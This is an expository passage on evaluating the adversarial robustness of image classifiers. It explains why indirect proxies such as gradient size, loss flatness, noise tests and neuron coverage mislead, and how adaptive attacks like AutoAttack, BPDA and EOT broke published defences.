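Many papers report something simpler than CLEVER, the size of the gradient at the test image itself. This is weaker evidence, because it describes the slope at one point only. What has to be added can be read off a second bound that Weng and colleagues derive in their reply, for smooth models:

m(x') ≥ m(x) − b · d − ½ · a · d².

Here b is the size of the gradient at x, and a is a bound on how fast the gradient can change anywhere in the ball. Take a margin of 1.5 and b = 1. If the gradient never changed, the answer would be safe up to a distance of 1.5. The formula guarantees only 0.16 when a = 100, and nothing if a can be arbitrarily large. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) proves that a small gradient of the loss is sufficient for robustness when combined with a limit on how much that gradient can vary.

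A developer can also shrink the gradient of the loss almost to zero without changing any of the model's answers. For example, if a two-class model has a margin of 1.5 and the gradient of that margin has size 10, the gradient of the usual training loss has size about 1.8. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 keeps the same score highest at every input, so every adversarial example still works. But the margin is now 150, the model is almost perfectly confident, and the gradient of the loss has shrunk to about 10^−62, which many programs would round to zero.

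Training for small gradients can still be useful. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported that penalising large input gradients during training gave at least as much robustness as adversarial training. Several other defences based on small gradients then turned out to have masked their gradients, and by 2019, according to *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, researchers had become sceptical of the approach. Later results were better. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), an ImageNet model trained with such a penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained models. That figure is based on the model's accuracy against AutoAttack, not on the size of its gradients.

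### Flat loss surfaces

Researchers also argue for robustness by plotting the loss around an image along two directions, usually the gradient and one random direction, and showing that the defended model's surface is flatter. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) does this for a CIFAR-10 network and infers that the model is less sensitive to small changes and more robust. The plot covers only a two-dimensional plane, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. If the model masks its gradients, even the gradient direction may be no more informative than a random one, and the plane can easily miss every adversarial example in the perturbation ball.

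Flatness can also refer to the model's weights, meaning that small changes to them barely raise the loss. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a published certificate that converts a measure of this kind of flatness into a safe radius, within which the loss is meant to be guaranteed not to rise by more than a chosen amount. The proof assumes that the loss gradient is zero for every training example once training has reached a minimum, but only the average gradient is zero there.

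Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1, two of them labelled class 1 and the other class 0. The best possible model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. For the examples of class 1, reducing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the formula's bound. If the tolerated rise is 0.0001, the certificate gives a radius of 0.0299, but a change of 0.01 already raises the loss by more than that tolerance. The predicted class stays the same in this example, so only the loss guarantee fails.

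Two classifiers with identical outputs can also have very different flatness values. Adding the same set of numbers to every class's weights in the last layer leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged but can make the flatness measure arbitrarily large.

Opazo checked the effect of the missing gradient term on five trained CIFAR-10 networks by changing the features that feed the last layer. With a tolerated rise of 0.10, a radius based on curvature alone was wrong for 24% of the 10,240 combinations of network and image. The repaired formula has both a gradient term and a curvature term, like the margin bound above, and is correct for changes to those features. Converting it into a radius for changes to the image also requires a proved Lipschitz bound for the layers that compute the features.

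### Smooth attack paths

An iterative attack such as PGD produces a record of the loss at each step, the direction of each gradient, and the step at which the model's answer first becomes wrong. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether a slowly rising loss and consistent gradient directions indicate that a model is robust. The test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

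Durgule trained a small network with two convolutional layers in three ways: normally, with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and with adversarial training at 0.2. To measure accuracy under attack, Durgule ran twenty-step PGD from three random starts on all 10,000 test images.

| Training | No attack | PGD at 0.1 | PGD at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
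| Adversarial, radius 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For the attack paths, Durgule used 3,000 images that each model classified correctly, with one random start per image, and mainly analysed the paths at radius 0.1. The loss rose quickly for the normally trained network but slowly for the two adversarially trained ones, which ended at similar averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this small difference with the 60-percentage-point gap between those two networks at radius 0.2, and concludes that average loss does not reliably separate robust models from weaker ones.

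That comparison is weaker than it looks. The loss curves come from attacks at radius 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies are only about two points apart, so similar curves are to be expected. The result does show that a diagnostic taken at one radius can fail to reveal a collapse at a larger one, but accuracy under attack at 0.1 doesn't reveal it either.

The gradient directions provide better evidence. Durgule measured how closely successive gradients agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 therefore had far less stable gradients, but it was slightly more robust at 0.1 and much more robust at 0.2. Ranking the two networks by gradient stability would have put the less robust one first.

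Durgule found that the number of attack steps before the first wrong answer separated the models best. This count is close to a direct measure of robustness to the attack, since the images that survive all twenty steps are those the attack failed to break. At radius 0.1, it cannot have shown a large difference in survival between the two adversarially trained networks, because their accuracies imply that roughly 85% and 89% of the initially correct images survived. The study used one dataset, one small network architecture and one attack, PGD.

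### Training for one definition of robustness and checking another

Even a formal property that sounds like robustness can act as a proxy when it differs from the property in the claim. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four definitions, all of which apply to every point in the ball around an image:

- *Classification robustness*: the correct class keeps the highest score. This is local robustness as defined earlier.
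- *Strong classification robustness*: the output for the correct class stays above a threshold, here 0.52.
- *Standard robustness*: the model's outputs move by no more than a fixed amount δ.
- *Lipschitz robustness*: the outputs move by no more than L times the distance from the original image.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = L × ε, because an output that changes by at most L times the distance between inputs changes by at most L × ε anywhere in the ball. But standard robustness neither implies classification robustness nor follows from it. If the probability of the correct class drops from 51% to 49%, the predicted class may change even though the output has barely changed. A rise from 51% to 91% is a large change in the output, but the predicted class stays the same.

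Casadio and colleagues trained small networks with a penalty for breaking one of the last three properties, using an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. They then ran the Marabou verifier on 200 test images each from Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs. The table gives the share of images for which each property held.

| Trained for | Classification, clothing | Standard, clothing | Classification, signs | Standard, signs |
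|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Strong classification | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Lipschitz | 34.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

On the clothing images, training for standard robustness raised standard robustness from 0.5% to 65.8%, but classification robustness only from 1.5% to 2.0%. The traffic-sign network trained for Lipschitz robustness had standard robustness on 97% of images but kept the correct answer throughout the ball on only 4.5%. This can happen because standard robustness at δ = 10 allows every score to move by 10. The correct class can lose 10 while a rival gains 10, so the margin can fall by 20, and the correct answer is guaranteed only where the margin is more than 20.

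Training for strong classification robustness did little to improve classification robustness, even though Casadio and colleagues show that the first implies the second whenever the threshold is above 0.5. Their argument assumes that the outputs are probabilities, which sum to 1. The networks they tested output raw scores between −100 and 100, so the correct class could score above 0.52 even when another class scored higher.

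Casadio and colleagues instead conclude from the table that developers should train for Lipschitz robustness, the stronger property, in order to verify standard robustness. They advise against both classification definitions because the answer for an ambiguous image should be able to change. That is a reasonable preference about how a model should behave, but a developer who claims that the answers will not change still has to prove classification robustness, and a high figure for standard robustness does not prove it.

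None of the networks, including the two trained for Lipschitz robustness, satisfied it on any image. Casadio and colleagues add that checking this property is not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou, so the result may partly reflect the verifier's limits.

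## Noise tests, coverage counts and other indirect evidence

The test of a defence that takes the least computation is to add random noise to the test images and count how many the model still classifies correctly. It needs no gradients. The result has some connection with robustness, because adversarially robust models tend to resist random noise better than ordinary ones, as Carlini and colleagues note. A misclassified noisy image inside the norm ball is an adversarial example, so a bad result can refute a claim of robustness. A good result is much weaker evidence, because noise changes the margin far less than an attack of the same size.

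### Noise and corruptions

Suppose a model computes its margin for a CIFAR-10 image as a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, each with weight 1/3072, plus a constant. For one image the margin is 0.01, and the ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or about 0.0314. An attacker lowers every value by the full radius, and the margin falls by

3072 × (1/3072) × 0.0314 = 0.0314,

about three times what the attacker needs. Now let noise raise or lower each value by the same 0.0314, with equal probability. Most of the changes cancel out, and the standard deviation of the change in the margin is

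0.0314 × √3072 / 3072 ≈ 0.0006.

A drop of 0.01 is nearly 18 standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, the chance that one noisy copy flips the answer is below 1 in 10^67. An attacker can flip it by moving each pixel by only 0.01, a third of the budget. Noise would have to move each pixel by about 0.55, more than half the full brightness range, to flip the answer even one time in six.

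This gap is widest when all the weights are equal. The attack is then √n times as strong as one standard deviation of the noise, where n is the number of pixel values. That is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If one pixel value had all the weight, noise would do as much damage as the attack half the time. Deep networks lie somewhere between these extremes, and a noise test does not show where.

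Running more random noise trials rarely solves the problem of missed failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) moved each image along a set of random directions and recorded the shortest distance at which a network's answer changed. For the same networks, they also counted how many small steps an iterative attack needed to change the answer. The two measures broadly agreed on CIFAR-10, where the undefended network came last on both, but not on ImageNet. Of the five ImageNet networks, the undefended one had the second-longest random distance, 35.2, compared with 18.1 to 26.1 for three adversarially trained ones, but the attack changed its answer in the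 fewest steps, 2.2 on average. The attack needed 3.0 steps for the network with the longest random distance, 45.2, and 19.9 for the network that was hardest to attack.

Tests with common corruptions, such as snow and blur, matter for a camera that works outdoors, but a snowy picture usually lies far outside the norm ball, so neither success nor failure on it settles a claim about the ball. Robustness to adversarial attacks also doesn't guarantee robustness to corruptions. A network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had 36.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box PGD attack that reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero, yet Guo and colleagues found it vulnerable to corruptions. Carlini and colleagues recommend corruption tests for defences that claim general robustness, provided that the developers have not trained on the same corruptions.

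### Neuron coverage

Software testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, because a line that never runs may hide a bug. This is little help with a neural network, since a single image runs nearly all of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to leave much of their behaviour untested.

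The figure depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same input produces 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. A more serious problem is that coverage describes the tests, and a model can fail tests that cover it well. The linear model above has only one neuron, so a single image gives it 100% coverage, but its adversarial examples remain. Guo and colleagues used a finer version that divides each neuron's output range into 100 sections and counts the sections reached. On CIFAR-10, images altered by PGD covered 93.2% of the sections in the undefended network, which classified none of its attacked images correctly. The most robust network they tested had lower coverage, 83.2%, and 55.5% accuracy under PGD.

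Researchers comparing many models have mostly failed to find a link between coverage and robustness. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 100 models, 75 of them retrained on adversarial examples. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with CLEVER scores, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with a Lipschitz bound multiplied across layers. Increases in coverage after retraining did not correlate with increases in either score, apart from one negative correlation. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, still cites this study as evidence that the link between coverage and robustness is weak. But CLEVER and the multiplied bound are poor guides to robustness, so the study mainly shows that coverage correlates poorly with other proxies for it.

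Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, provide better evidence because they measured accuracy under attack. Across eight models and three datasets, training sets with higher coverage did not consistently produce more robust models. Tools that search for high coverage did find adversarial examples, but usually with larger and more visible changes than gradient attacks make.

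Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to raise coverage directly. To PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack they added a term that rewards a more even spread of neuron activity, and they generated 2,095 test suites. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the attack's success, and 33 showed a negative one. Some loss of success is expected when an attack pursues a second goal, but if high coverage exposed errors, this goal should have helped. *DeepXplore* and similar tools do find errors, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes this to the search for errors itself, since adversarial examples turn up throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide.

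Newer criteria avoid thresholds, but it is doubtful whether they count as coverage. One from 2023, NLC, uses the variance of each neuron's outputs and how different neurons' outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower it. Two tests that give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's inventors therefore ignore any test that would lower the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments, the order reduced the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still be useful for guiding tools that generate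 tests.

### Statistics that separate adversarial from normal inputs

Many detectors rely on a number that tends to differ between ordinary and adversarial images, such as how far the neurons' outputs lie from those seen in training. Even if the values for the two groups barely overlap, adversarial examples may not have a recognisable signature.

Suppose the statistic averages 1.0 on ordinary images and 3.0 on PGD examples, and a detector that flags everything above 2.0 catches 98% of the PGD examples. An attacker who knows this rule will search for an image with a negative margin and a statistic below 2.0. The 98% detection rate doesn't show whether such an image exists, because PGD wasn't set up to keep the statistic below 2.0. An evaluator can test the detector directly by running the attacker's search.

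According to Gilmer and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors, and a clearer statement of whether the attacker or the defender moves first might have prevented the cycle of proposing and breaking them. A detector trained on samples of a known attack might be useful against spammers who reuse old attacks, if the developer keeps updating it. But it does not support a claim about every point in a norm ball.

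Carlini and Wagner also tested detectors against attackers who didn't know the detectors were there, to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not making that purpose explicit, and asked people not to cite the work to justify assuming such an attacker.

### Gradients that look like the object

An ordinary network's input gradient usually looks like static when drawn as a picture, but the gradients of adversarially trained networks often show recognisable outlines of the object. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from standard ones, which may explain the difference. Some developers therefore show pictures with recognisable outlines as evidence of robustness.

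It is possible to produce the picture without the robustness. Take any vulnerable two-class model with margin m(x) and change the margin to

m'(x) = m(x) + 0.001 · sin(K‖x‖²/2), with K = 1,000,000,

where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the image. No margin changes by more than 0.001, so every adversarial example with a margin below −0.001 still works. The gradient, however, becomes

∇m'(x) = ∇m(x) + 1000 · cos(K‖x‖²/2) · x.

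For almost any image, the second term is much larger than the first, and it is a multiple of the image, so the gradient at a photograph of a dog now looks like the dog or its photographic negative.

Nobody is likely to build this by accident, but the example shows that recognisable gradients don't guarantee robustness. A picture of a gradient also doesn't specify the perturbation radius within which a model is robust.

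### One fixed or transferred attack

Surviving an attack is more direct evidence of robustness than any of these measures, because the images lie in the ball and someone has tried to make the model fail. The evidence is weak if the attack was fixed in advance. Carlini and colleagues regard evaluation against attacks not adapted to the defence as "of very limited utility", and they also warn against testing only with the attack used in training. Yan and colleagues retrained models on either images from coverage-guided tools or PGD examples, and the models resisted the method that generated their training images but not the other.

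A transferred attack uses adversarial examples generated on one model to attack another. These examples often work and can expose a defence that has only masked its gradients, but they can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Guo and colleagues generated examples on Inception-v3 and tried them on five ImageNet networks of a different design, which they also attacked directly. The table gives accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

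| Network | No attack | Transferred PGD | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (PAT) | 74.2% | 26.6% | 5.5% |
| TRADES | 40.6% | 37.8% | 4.4% |
| ALP | 56.2% | 55.7% | 0.4% |
| Denoising | 62.0% | 63.1% | 6.8% |

The undefended network had the highest accuracy under the transferred attack and the lowest under the direct one. The denoising network scored slightly higher on the transferred images than on the originals. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network did come last under the transferred attack, but that attack overstated the accuracy of the four defended networks by 23 to 42 percentage points compared with white-box PGD.

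### The case for indirect measures

Computing robustness within a norm ball exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. Gilmer and colleagues blame this difficulty for a cycle in which researchers publish defences and others break them. By 2018, Gilmer's group had counted 18 defences that proved weaker than reported. They consider accuracy on new kinds of altered images a more reliable measure of progress, "if still limited".

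Gilmer and colleagues propose collecting families of changes that preserve an image's content, keeping one or more families out of training, and testing on those. Holding some back is essential because a network can learn to handle a particular distortion without becoming robust in general. For instance, networks trained on the distorted text of CAPTCHAs can read it better than people can. Gilmer and colleagues also want measures of how well a change preserves content, but some of the best available measures are neural networks, whose robustness is also in question.

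This argument is good when no norm ball describes the attacker well, since held-out changes may then be the best test available. It is weaker for a claim about a norm ball. A quick test that was always right would quickly solve the NP-hard verification problem, so if no quick solution exists, every quick proxy must be wrong about some networks. Attacks can be wrong too, but only by making a model look more robust than it is.

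Large sets of metrics are useful for diagnosis. Guo and colleagues' framework has 23, covering the tests, the visibility of the changes, the model's confidence, corruptions and internal activity. They found, for example, that some adversarially trained models give wrong answers with high confidence when an attack succeeds, which matters to a developer who plans to reject low-confidence answers.

Combining the metrics does not strengthen the evidence of robustness, however. Dong and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both found that many coverage criteria correlate with one another, so three good coverage figures may be no more informative than one. Guo and colleagues rate TRADES lower partly because its random-direction distance on CIFAR-10 was 9.0, while other defended networks scored 9.1 to 10.0. Random directions predicted the ImageNet attacks poorly, so a gap that small should count for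 little compared with accuracy under a strong attack.

| Proxy | What it can suggest | What it cannot show | Direct test to run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under random noise | Fragility, if accuracy is low | That no chosen change in the ball works | White-box attack at the same radius |
| Accuracy under corruptions | How the model copes with weather or blur | Robustness inside a norm ball | White-box attack; held-out corruptions for a broader claim |
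| Neuron coverage | Which activity the tests have not reached | That the model answers correctly there | Attack that maximises the loss, ignoring coverage |
| Detection statistic | That a known attack leaves traces | That every adversarial example leaves them | Attack on the classifier and detector together |
| Human-looking gradients | That the model may use recognisable features | Any safe radius | White-box attack, plus one that needs no gradients |
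| One fixed attack | Failure, if it succeeds | Resistance to other attacks | Attack designed for this defence |
| Transferred attack | Masked gradients, if it beats the white-box attack | Robustness, if it fails | White-box attack on the defended model |
| Battery of metrics | Where and how a model goes wrong | More than its best direct test shows | Strong attacks, then a verifier where feasible |

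## Attack the defence with methods fitted to it

A direct test of a defence usually begins with PGD, run from several random starts and with enough steps that more would not change the result. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 steps in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Restarting from new points can often lower the measured accuracy by another 10% or more, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

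An evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose one attack leaves 550 of 1,000 images correctly classified and another leaves 580, but only 480 are correctly classified under both. Accuracy under attack is then 48%, and reporting the stronger attack's 55% would overstate it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

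Badly chosen settings for PGD can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many such failures to the step size and the loss. They designed AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that the evaluator doesn't have to tune.

Its version of PGD, called Auto-PGD, starts with steps of size 2ε, the full width of the ball. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same for the whole period between checks and the loss reached no new high. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. This lets the attack explore the ball early on, then search more closely around the best point found.

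Large scores can make the gradient of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, round to zero, as in the earlier example. Croce and Hein replace this loss with a ratio of score differences:

DLR = −(score of correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

With scores of 5.0 for the correct class and 3.5 and 2.0 for two others, the value is −1.5/3.0 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −150/300, which is still −0.5, so a developer cannot hide the gradient by rescaling the scores.

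AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that flips the answer, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

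The table shows the accuracy that four CIFAR-10 defences kept under each attack at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255. In order, the defences are adversarial training, one from a paper by Atzmon and colleagues, one from a paper by Pang and colleagues, and k-winners-take-all, which changes the network's activation function.

| Defence | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
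|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same results on adversarial training, but at least one attack fails badly on the other defences. FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all model on any image, and the cross-entropy attack barely lowered the accuracy of the models of Atzmon and Pang. In these rows, combining the attacks improves on the best single attack by only a point or two. The suite is useful mainly because an evaluator need not guess in advance which attack will work.

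AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the published claims for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the claim, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models with a modified suite that averages 20 gradients per step and leaves out FAB. Accuracy was below the claimed figure for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven.

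RobustBench, the public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Beside the AutoAttack figure it gave each model's best known robust accuracy, which is lower when someone has found a better attack on that model. Accuracy under the standard test has risen slowly, from 59.53%, the highest CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, to about 74%, the record that Bartoldson and colleagues set in 2024.

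Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a "minimal test". It runs the same four attacks on every model. If a defence rounds its input, three of the four may have no gradient to follow. If it includes a detector, none of them is designed to evade it. A developer can also keep adjusting a defence until these four attacks fail. A good AutoAttack score is therefore a reason to start designing an adaptive attack, one built with full knowledge of the defence.

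### Recovering a useful gradient

The most common obstacle is gradient masking, in which the model still has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, and they describe three causes: operations with no useful derivative, randomness, and very long computations.

Thermometer encoding is a defence of the first sort. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which levels the value exceeds, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel almost never changes the row, so the gradient is almost always zero. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model forwards but replaces the encoding step with a smooth function that approximates it when computing the gradient.

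The one-input staircase model shows why this works. Its gradient at x = 0.05 is zero, although its answer becomes wrong just above x = 0.1. If the attacker ignores the staircase when computing the gradient, the margin appears to fall by 10 per unit of x. The attacker can then increase x by 0.06 to reach 0.11, where the real model, with its staircase, gives the wrong answer. Unlike the CLEVER score, an attack can work with an inaccurate gradient, because its success depends on the real model's answer at the final point.

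The attacker should use the substitute only to compute gradients. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, their attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective. For a step that cleans up an image but barely changes it, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.

Randomness calls for averaging. If a defence draws random numbers r each time it runs, the attacker draws n sets of them and uses

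average gradient = (1/n) · Σ ∇L(x, y; rᵢ).

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws of the defence's randomness. If the true average gradient for a pixel is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3, one draw has the wrong sign 37% of the time, the average of 10 draws 15% of the time, and the average of 100 draws less than 0.1% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign, so averaging a few dozen draws can turn a nearly random search into an effective one.

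One ImageNet defence resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded it at random to 331. This allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and its developers called an attack over a large number of them "computationally impossible". But EOT only has to sample a few combinations at each step. Athalye and colleagues broke the defence completely, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten of ten tries.

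A gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit as it passes back through a very long computation. PixelDefend cleans up each input by using an image-generating model to replace it, pixel by pixel, with a more probable image nearby. Its developers dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem with BPDA. They also describe a change of variables for such defences. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing a function h whose outputs the clean-up step leaves unchanged, and then searches over z, so the gradient has to pass only through h and the classifier.

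An attack can fail because its loss is poorly chosen, even when the gradients are accurate, or because a numerical detail corrupts both. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied applied log(exp(s)) to each score s. This equals s in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and attacks succeeded once it was removed. They also warn about inconsistent losses, where a higher loss does not mean a better attack. Even an attack that maximises such a loss perfectly can produce an image that the defence handles correctly.

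### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attackers. They excluded two others that came with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table lists the cases with a stated accuracy before and after the attacks.

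| Defence | Dataset | Obstacle | Claimed | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | No useful derivative | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | No useful derivative | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | No derivative, randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long computation | 46% | 9% |

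Defense-GAN, the one partial failure, replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, so a version that always found the closest image would have had 0% accuracy against them. The real version finds it only approximately, which disrupted the attack and limited its success to 45% of images.

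One of the seven was an awkward inclusion, because its developers had proposed it as a statistic for describing adversarial examples, not as a defence. The two defences that withstood the attacks were both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at radius 0.031. Adding thermometer encoding to it reduced accuracy to 30%, because the combined model had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one.

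### Thirteen defences already tested with adaptive attacks

After these results, developers began to design attacks on their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then studied thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had withstood their developers' own adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one. In most cases they reduced the defended model's accuracy to that of an undefended or baseline model. They contacted all the developers, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

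All thirteen defences failed, but we can't use this to estimate how often published defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas and took only one where two seemed likely to fail for the same reason. They did report every defence they had picked at the outset, so they did not drop any that resisted. Their attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking what their own defence required.

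The k-winners-take-all defence shows how a robustness claim can be made and then fail. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest outputs, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient doesn't predict them even a little further away. The developers intended this. They claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 for an adversarially trained network, and 13.1% for an ordinary one. Their evidence came from gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, and from adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network.

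Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD with 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient computed on one flat stretch is valid only there, which suggested averaging over a region much wider than the stretches. At each step, the final attack estimated the overall slope of the loss from 20,000 random points around the current image, spread with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16% for the adversarially trained network and 0% for the ordinary one.

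That is about two million evaluations per image, far more than a normal PGD run, but the idea is no more complicated than EOT. The defence did worse than adversarial training alone, which keeps more than 40% accuracy at this radius.

AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 18.50% for k-winners-take-all. The comparison is rough because the two networks may not be the same (their claimed robust accuracies were 52.4% and 50.0%), but it gives an idea of what a standard suite can miss. AutoAttack would have shown that the claim was false, but readers would still have thought the defence protected nearly a fifth of the images.

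### Detectors

An attack on a defence with a detector has to get past the classifier and the detector with the same image. The attacker can add the detector's statistic to the loss as a penalty, but then has to balance two goals that may conflict. Tramèr and colleagues advise against extra loss terms unless a simpler attack fails, and one of their thirteen cases shows a simpler attack.

The defence, from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, relies on noise. It measures how far the predicted class leads each other class, adds random noise to the image several times, and measures the average lead again. If the lead shrinks by more than a threshold, the detector rejects the image. Take a threshold of 3 and these invented numbers:

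| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinks by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 6 | 5 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD example | 20 | 8 | 12 | Rejected |
| Smallest-change example | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | Rejected |
| Example imitating another photograph | 6 | 5 | 1 | Accepted |

PGD raises the wrong class's score as high as it can, so the model is abnormally confident in its wrong answer. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops at the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer back to the correct class.

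The developers had tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with EOT so that the wrong answer would survive noise. The detector still caught most of the resulting images because the attack was still maximising confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead recorded the model's scores for an ordinary photograph of another class and used PGD to make the attacked image produce the same scores. The classifier was wrong every time. The detection rate at radius 8/255 fell from the claimed 71.4% to 17% for the version with one noise source and 10% for the version with ten. When they added EOT to this attack, the detector caught none of the attacked images, although it rejected some untouched photographs.

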